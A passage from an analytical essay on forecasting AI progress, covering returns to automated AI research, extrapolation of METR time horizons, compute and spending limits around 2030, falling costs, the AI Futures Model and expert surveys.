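In the first case, each doubling of the AI workforce speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.75 = 1.68, while the harder problems slow it by a factor of 2^0.5 = 1.41, so growth becomes 1.19 times as fast. In the second case, each doubling speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.25 = 1.19, which does not make up for the harder problems. Software still becomes 32 times as efficient, but this takes 7.3 years instead of 3.6.

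If r stayed at 1.5, the doubling times would keep shrinking and efficiency would become infinite after 6.3 years. That is impossible, so at some point r would have to fall below 1 or another limit would take over, but the equation can't be used to predict when.

The result also depends on AI no longer needing people to do research. Tadepalli finds that when AI can do only some research tasks, it has to take over more of the remaining ones fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. It also has to become more efficient fast enough, or the fixed number of chips will be spread over more and more tasks without adding enough research effort.

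### How large the returns are

Chan and colleagues cite research by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, uses an estimate of about 1.25, drawn from fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

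Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the takeover of human tasks, he uses METR's time horizons and gets 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An intelligence explosion requires both values to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of his simulations. He concludes that an explosion is plausible but uncertain.

The main weakness is the measurement of past efficiency gains, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in 85% of the runs where efficiency progress was fastest (the top fifth) and in none of the runs where it was slowest (the bottom fifth). The historical data also come from research done by people, often in fields other than language models. Returns to research could be different for AI systems that all have similar strengths and blind spots.

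Most of these estimates also leave out the computation needed for experiments, and including it could reverse the answer. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.55 within research effort, as in Greenblatt's model, and the computation for experiments is fixed. The effective λ in the first case above then falls from 0.75 to 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.41. With β still at 0.5, r becomes 0.83, and growth slows down instead of speeding up.

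*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that acceleration depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, the original condition applies. If it is a poor substitute, progress could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if research were so productive that even a constant number of human researchers would produce ever faster growth. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest a serious bottleneck if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI may find better ways to do this.

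These thresholds assume a fixed number of chips, but AI companies keep adding more. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for some time even with r below 1. The acceleration would then depend on continued investment in chips and power stations, which take years to build.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier after the report.

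In one version of her calculation, doubling overall progress requires software to progress three times as fast, which takes 9 times the labour. On the same assumptions, reaching four times the original overall speed would require software to progress seven times as fast as it originally did, which would take 7² = 49 times the original labour. The harder problems that remain would raise this requirement further, while more computation for experiments would lower it.

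The central disagreement is whether AI can provide that much help. Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up more and more. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew from 1% to 26% in five months, which gives her view some support, but the share is weak evidence of how important that work was. The next large gain may require AI to choose which experiments are worth running, and METR found only early signs that it can contribute at that level without people.

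## Extending a trend five, ten and twenty years ahead

Even if AI doesn't speed up its own development any more than it already does, extending present trends by a few years produces enormous numbers. Some of these numbers are useful for planning and others are meaningless, as a single projection shows.

### A worked projection

Take a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thought it could measure reliably in May 2026. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after n months it will be

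time horizon = 16 hours × 2^(n ÷ d)

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at 3.6 months, while METR (2026) gives about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. Five years is 60 months, which allows 16.7 doublings at the faster rate and 8.6 at the slower one. The faster rate multiplies the time horizon by about 100,000 and the slower rate by about 380. With 40 hours in a working week and 2,000 in a working year, the projection looks like this:

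| Years ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 working weeks | 1.3 working weeks |
| 5 | 830 working years | 3 working years |
| 10 | 87 million working years | 1,200 working years |
| 20 | about 10¹⁸ working years | 170 million working years |

A career lasts about 40 working years, so nobody could time a person on a longer task. Large teams put thousands of working years into one project, but they divide it into much shorter tasks. The faster projection passes 40 working years in under four years, and the slower one in just over seven. After twenty years, even the slower rate gives more than 100 million working years, too long for the unit to be meaningful.

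The projection also assumes that nothing else changes along the way. An AI that could do a year of research unaided would probably affect how fast AI improves, how much companies invest in it and what governments allow. A trend can therefore help us estimate when AI will reach a threshold, but not what the world will be like long afterward.

Going from 16-hour tasks to one-year tasks takes 7 doublings, or 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one. The starting point matters less than the rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 brings the date forward by 5 months at the faster rate and 9 at the slower one.

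These dates apply to tidy tasks with automatic scores. Naam found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long when inferred from test scores as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google observed in its own. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay these dates by 18 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

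### How forecast errors grow

Tests of extrapolation on other technologies offer a way to estimate how wrong such a projection may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. At each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent years of data available, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

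They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount of typical size K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock shifts every later year too. If a factory fire makes chips 10% more expensive than the model forecast, its forecasts for all later years rise by 10% too.

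Two kinds of error build up in such a forecast, and the formula for the expected squared error contains both:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The forecast is for τ steps ahead and uses m past changes. The term τ comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. The term τ² ÷ m comes from misjudging the average rate of progress, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K.

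The formula correctly described how errors grew as forecasts extended further ahead, but actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks tend to persist, so that an unusually good year often precedes another good one. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable, which suggests that AI progress may be hard to predict too. Their test probably makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is, because they left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

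*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a short AI series to try the formula on. It converts results on WeirdML, the programming test that has shown no acceleration, into time horizons. These five models are roughly eight months apart:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 hours | 1.5 |
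| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 2.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 hours | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 1.7 |

The average step is 1.64 doublings, or one doubling every 4.9 months, and the steps vary around it with K = 0.65. Five years is 7.5 steps, so the central forecast is 12.3 more doublings, which gives a time horizon of about 95 working years. With m = 4, the expected squared error is

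0.65² × 3 × (7.5 + 7.5² ÷ 4) = 27.3

The square root is 5.2 doublings, a factor of nearly 40 in either direction. The forecast for 2031 therefore runs from about 2.5 to 3,600 working years, and a wider range would be sensible because real errors tend to be larger than the formula predicts. With 16 past changes that varied as much, the error would fall to 2.3 doublings, a factor of 5.

The same uncertainty is much more manageable when expressed as time. At one doubling every 4.9 months, an error of 5.2 doublings is about two years. A forecast of how capable AI will be in 2031 therefore has an almost useless range, but a forecast of when AI will pass a given level may be off by only a couple of years. This example is rough, because it rests on only four changes and Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs, not on time horizons. The contrast would remain with better data, though, because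 when a quantity grows this fast, small errors in timing become huge errors in size.

### Why the causes matter

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will keep growing as before, but the trend line doesn't show whether one of them is about to slow down. The main causes of AI progress are computation, better algorithms, data and research labour. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats computation as the key cause and the others as important too.

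The case for computation rests largely on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. The curve from the self-play pretraining of Cowsik and colleagues is one example. A common form separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

error = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is a level no model can get below. The other letters are constants researchers estimate from many training runs. If a and b are both 0.3, halving the second and third terms takes ten times as many parameters and tokens. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so it rises a hundredfold. Steady improvement therefore requires resources to keep multiplying, and progress slows if they grow by the same amount each year.

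If a company runs out of useful text, D stops growing and the third term in the formula stops shrinking. A larger model can then reduce only the second term.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the regularity of scaling laws among the more reliable inputs to AI forecasts. However, these laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and we cannot tell from that which jobs it can do. They also describe pretraining, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

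Splitting a trend into its causes does not always improve a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made with forecasts based only on time. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. When causes grow steadily, time predicts the trend nearly as well as they do. Splitting the trend is useful when there is reason to expect a cause to change, as there is for computation around 2030.

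### Growth and limits around 2030

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Each year, companies spend about 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance. Multiplied together, these increases give 5.2, which roughly accounts for the growth. Most of the growth comes from higher spending rather than better chips.

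Money will probably limit how long the trend can continue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and four more years at that rate would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US economic output. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written early in 2026, likewise argues that scaling beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The limit isn't fixed, because investors would pay more if AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work. But sustaining this growth would require trillions of dollars in annual revenue within a few years.

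The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is rising 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the largest training run grows 5 times a year, its share of the new supply doubles annually. A run that took 3% of the supply today would take nearly all of it after five years, leaving almost nothing for customers. Training growth would have to fall towards 2.5 times a year before then, unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, but this helps the use of AI more than pretraining.

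The time needed to build data centres and supply them with power limits how fast computing can grow. The largest data centres need close to a gigawatt, about enough for a million American homes, and take around two years to build. If the largest site's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold each year and chips became no more efficient, it would need 39 gigawatts after four years, roughly 8% of average US electricity generation. More efficient chips would reduce that considerably, and companies can spread training across several sites, but new power stations and grid connections also take years.

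The long building times make the next year or two easier to predict than the years after. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's collection of posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would therefore grow 2.5 times in about 14 months, while training computation would grow 6.5 times on the present trend. To keep to that trend, developers would have to run training for longer or spread it over several sites.

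Data is a less strict limit. Developers may use up the public stock of human text around 2028, but they can generate more training material for tasks where a program can check the result.

Epoch AI expects training computation and spending to keep growing through 2030. The table shows how much a later slowdown would matter, using effective compute, a measure that combines computation and algorithms by counting a more efficient method as extra computation. It assumes that better algorithms currently multiply effective compute by 3 each year, and that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Both assumptions are simplifications, and published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

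| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (current) | 3 times | 15 times | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times (limited by chip supply) | 3 times | 7.5 times | 4.8 months |
| 1.5 times (flat spending, better chips) | 3 times | 4.5 times | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 12 months |

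The last row is included because researchers need computation for experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly once growth in computation slowed. Progress would continue even in that case. If growth ran at the current rate for four years and then dropped to one doubling a year, ten years would contain 19 doublings instead of 33. This slowdown could delay thresholds that AI would otherwise pass just after 2030 by years, without affecting those it passes earlier.

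If AI is already responsible for much of the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, research labour may grow quickly just as money and chips become scarcer. Whether it could make up for that scarcity depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### Falling costs

Progress also makes existing abilities cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, a model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

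The price of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. The cost of a given score drops by a factor of 75 a year when it is first reached, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Extrapolating from the first few months greatly overstates how fast prices will fall. This may be one reason estimates differ so much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

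Prices also reflect more than technical progress. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price decline. Another reader distinguished the cost of an answer from the cost of finished work, which includes retries, checks and a person's approval. The cost of finished work probably falls much more slowly, because the cost of a person's time does not fall 13-fold in a year.

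As costs fall, AI work that only a large company can afford today may become ordinary within a few years. The Navier–Stokes effort used computing worth about $15 million at public prices. If the cost of similar work fell by a factor of 4.7 each year, it would be about $144,000 after three years. If it fell by a factor of 13 each year, it would be under $7,000. Nobody has measured cost trends for research on that scale, and trends measured on exam questions may be a poor guide to it. But the spread of existing abilities could keep changing work for years even if the best models stopped improving.

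### Exponential, S-shaped or faster

An exponential curve has a constant doubling time. An S-shaped curve begins the same way, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. A faster-than-exponential curve has doubling times that keep shrinking, as the feedback model of AI research allows. In this invented example, all three start at 1 hour with a doubling time of about six months:

| Years since the start | Exponential | S-shaped, with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | Each doubling 3% quicker than the last |
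|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 31 | 40 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 3,350 |
| 7.5 | 32,768 | 970 | 810,000 |

After two and a half years, the curves differ by less than a third, but the uncertainty in a single measured time horizon is often a factor of two, so no statistical test could reliably tell them apart. Five years later, the highest curve is more than 800 times the lowest.

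The ceiling of an S-shaped curve is especially hard to find from early data. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the value after two and a half years would be 31.9 hours instead of 31.0. One reason METR gives for not fitting such a curve is that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. It found that an exponential fit the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential describes that period well, but it can't rule out a ceiling well above the data.

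At the start of 2026, there was a reasonable case for an early slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the rapid growth since 2024 came from expanding reinforcement learning, which was still a small part of computing budgets. Once it became a large part, companies could no longer multiply it cheaply, and the doubling time would return to about 7 months in 2026 or 2027. There is no sign of this yet in the November update, which has a doubling time of 3.6 months, but the argument could still turn out to be right a year late.

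Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so which curve seems to fit also depends on the measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human results to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than people. The length of these tasks doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% time horizon over the same period.

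Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by choosing nearby thresholds. In the invented example, all three curves reach 500 hours between four and five years after the start. Their forecasts for 2,000 hours differ widely, and the S-shaped curve never reaches that level. For a distant threshold, forecasters have to choose between curves using evidence about causes, such as how long spending can keep multiplying.

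### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments can also decide to slow AI development. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

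Two to three days is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The delay holds up one training run at one company, while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but any model in which several companies are close together would give a small effect.

Joint limits could cause a much longer delay. Under the assumptions in the effective compute table, an agreement that cut the growth of training computation from 5 to 2.5 times a year would delay the one-year task from 25 months away to 34. If companies froze training computation and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the doubling time would be about 9 months and the one-year task would be more than five years away. If the freeze also covered experiments, it would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

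However, each company and country would gain by breaking such an agreement, so it would have to include a way to check how others use their chips. A temporary pause may also lose part of its effect once it ends, because companies could keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause, then train a much larger model. A pause may still be worthwhile if the aim is to gain time for safety research.

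A forecast for 2036 therefore has to assume something about policy, and many forecasts don't state what they assume. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. These are also more useful to a government, because they show what its own decisions might achieve.

### When a present failure is likely to last

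Low scores are a poor guide to how far away success is, so people can also go wrong by assuming that AI will still fail in 2036 at whatever it fails at now. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, a model whose time horizon is 10 doublings too short for a task has a 0.25% chance of completing it, and a 95% chance of scoring zero on a test of 20 such tasks. Yet its successors would succeed half the time within three years if their time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or in just under six years if they doubled every 7 months. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster during 2026.

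A failure is more likely to last if it has stayed equally severe through several generations of models while other abilities improved. This inference requires a test sensitive enough to detect partial progress. It also requires that developers have tried seriously to fix the problem, with targeted training, suitable software and plenty of computation. Many early failures disappear once developers do this, because nobody had worked on them before.

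Even a long plateau would be weak evidence of a lasting limit without an explanation of why more computation, more data and better algorithms could not overcome it. The explanation should also predict which related tasks the next model will fail, or something similar, because people can explain almost any failure after seeing it. They often drop these explanations once a new model succeeds.

The poor judgement of current models does not meet this standard. Success at work that requires judgement is often ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America, which is a good reason to expect slower progress than in programming. But the weakness has lessened, since METR's ratings of AI-designed tests rose within a year. Nobody knows whether the improvement will continue, and a plan that depends on AI having poor judgement in ten years would be very risky.

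Some limits would remain even with a better model. A system cannot know a fact that nobody has recorded and that it cannot observe. A drug's effects over ten years take ten years to observe directly. AI might reduce the number of trials by predicting which drugs are worth testing, but each trial of long-term effects would still take as long.

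## Forecasting models, expert opinion and their record

Forecasters turn a trend into a date by choosing a level of ability, then estimating how far AI is from it and how fast AI is closing the gap. Published dates for AI that could do nearly all human work run from 2027 to the twenty-second century, and much of the spread comes from these choices and estimates. Some of the same forecasters also made shorter-range predictions whose dates have now passed, so we can check how well their methods have worked.

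### Comparing AI with the brain

The oldest method treats the human brain as a computer and estimates when machines will match it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

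Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a detailed model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one. One of her anchors was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. She then estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow through cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

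The core of such a model is a short calculation:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose transformative AI needs 100 million times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far. If effective compute triples every year, reaching that level takes 16.8 years. If it grows 15-fold a year, which is the current rate under the trend assumptions used earlier, it takes 6.8 years. Faster growth also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated requirement. If the true requirement were 1,000 times larger, the wait would be 6.3 years longer at the slower rate and 2.6 years longer at the faster one.

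Growth was faster than modellers expected. Tom Davidson's later model, built on the same foundation, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. With newer data on computation and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which uses the same method, gives 2034.

Nobody knows whether the brain is a good guide to what training an AI requires. Irpan (2020), a machine learning researcher, argues in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that the method oversimplifies, and he relies on judgement instead. He moved his median date for AGI from 2050 to 2045, and his date for a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035. One reason was that methods for learning from unlabelled data improved faster than he expected. He had thought that larger models would need ever more human-labelled examples, which would hold progress back.

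### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project starts from the test results of existing AI systems instead of the brain. Its model has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The model extends METR's time horizons until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.
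2. AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone.
3. AI improves AI without human researchers, until it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The speed of the third stage depends heavily on whether better research judgement can keep accelerating progress by itself. Under the central settings of December 2025, it could not, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the one before. The group says data supports only some of its settings and the others are intuitive guesses.

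The forecasters then adjust the model's results using their own judgement. These are their median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December dates followed a move in the opposite direction, toward later dates, which came mostly from corrections to the group's model and much less from new evidence. With Lifland's central settings, the group's April 2025 model had given January 2027 for a similar milestone, and the new model gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored how improvements get harder to find. Including the computation needed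 for experiments added another year, and slower projected growth in chips and staff added one more. The remaining year came from changes to other settings, such as how fast time horizons were growing.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's revised tasks and results for new models led Kokotajlo in April to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

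In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating when AI would automate coding. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20:

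months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21

This calculation gives May 2028, or May 2029 if the uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range drawn from METR's trials with developers.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that a subconscious bias may have led the group to settings that confirmed its existing views.

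The ranges around the medians are also wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any delay that governments or companies choose to impose.

### The forecasts of November 2026

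METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI's contribution was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. He also gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

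Their methods give different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
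| Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Some of these dates could be too late, because extrapolating from staff reports or Anthropic's figures leaves out any further acceleration from automation. Others could be too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and Davidson's model gives 2027 only if AI progress starts to speed up further AI progress without needing more chips. The February date moves later when the simulations must also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

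The methods are also not independent, because most of them rely on METR's or Anthropic's information about one company. If AI accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, several of the forecast dates will move later together.

When a model gives a low chance to something that then happens, the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a model that gives a result a 4% chance, and puts the other 10% on a rival model that gives it a 40% chance. If the result occurs, the forecaster should then be only 47% sure of the first model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusion. Their February date comes from the same model, restricted to simulations to which it had assigned a low probability.

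Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Even without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His caution seems reasonable, because the public cannot examine the evidence behind METR's key number.

### What surveys of experts show

Large surveys give much later dates, and the dates depend heavily on the question:

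| Respondents | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every possible task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All human occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

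In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The median date they gave for machines beating people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for every occupation becoming automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating all labour also requires companies to deploy AI, but Grace and colleagues asked only when occupations would become automatable. Even with a single definition, answers can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on whether people estimate the chance of AGI by a certain year or name the year by which it has a certain chance.

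The answers also change quickly. A survey one year earlier had medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The 2026 figures come from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10% of that occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

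The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, with even odds reached only some time between 2050 and 2065. These dates are for when a majority of the panel agrees, which could be years after the technology exists.

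The panel's shorter-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030. If it doubled every seven months, the slowest of METR's estimates, it would reach 8 hours in September 2027. The median expert also expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the experts' dates for AGI depend on the same expectation of a slowdown, those dates are probably too late.

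Another reason some people expect AGI late is that they think tests are a poor guide to whether AI can do most jobs. They can hold this view and still expect rapid gains on tests, although in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. High scores alone should not change these people's minds, but a rise in the share of AI's freelance projects that clients accept should.

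### Why some forecasters expect a longer wait

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up its own development. Erdil doubts that AIs doing research with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could keep improving AI for long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more practice than people do, to disappear quickly once AI does all the research.

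The self-training experiments partly fit Erdil's doubts, because models that practised on problems they had written themselves often stopped improving without outside material. But those models were small, and nobody has run the relevant experiment, which would use AI systems good enough at research to redesign the training method.

Erdil has also made testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His 2040 forecast would still fall well within a twenty-year plan.

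Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in fields where a program can check the answer. His argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making training code faster, and weaker for choosing which experiments to run, where METR still finds AI well short of a good researcher.

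### Predictions that came due in 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. These are some of the results, together with two from other sources:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | 2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | It did |
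| When will AI solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem? (December 2024) | about 2054, from over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32%, from Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88%, from a forecasting survey | 81% |

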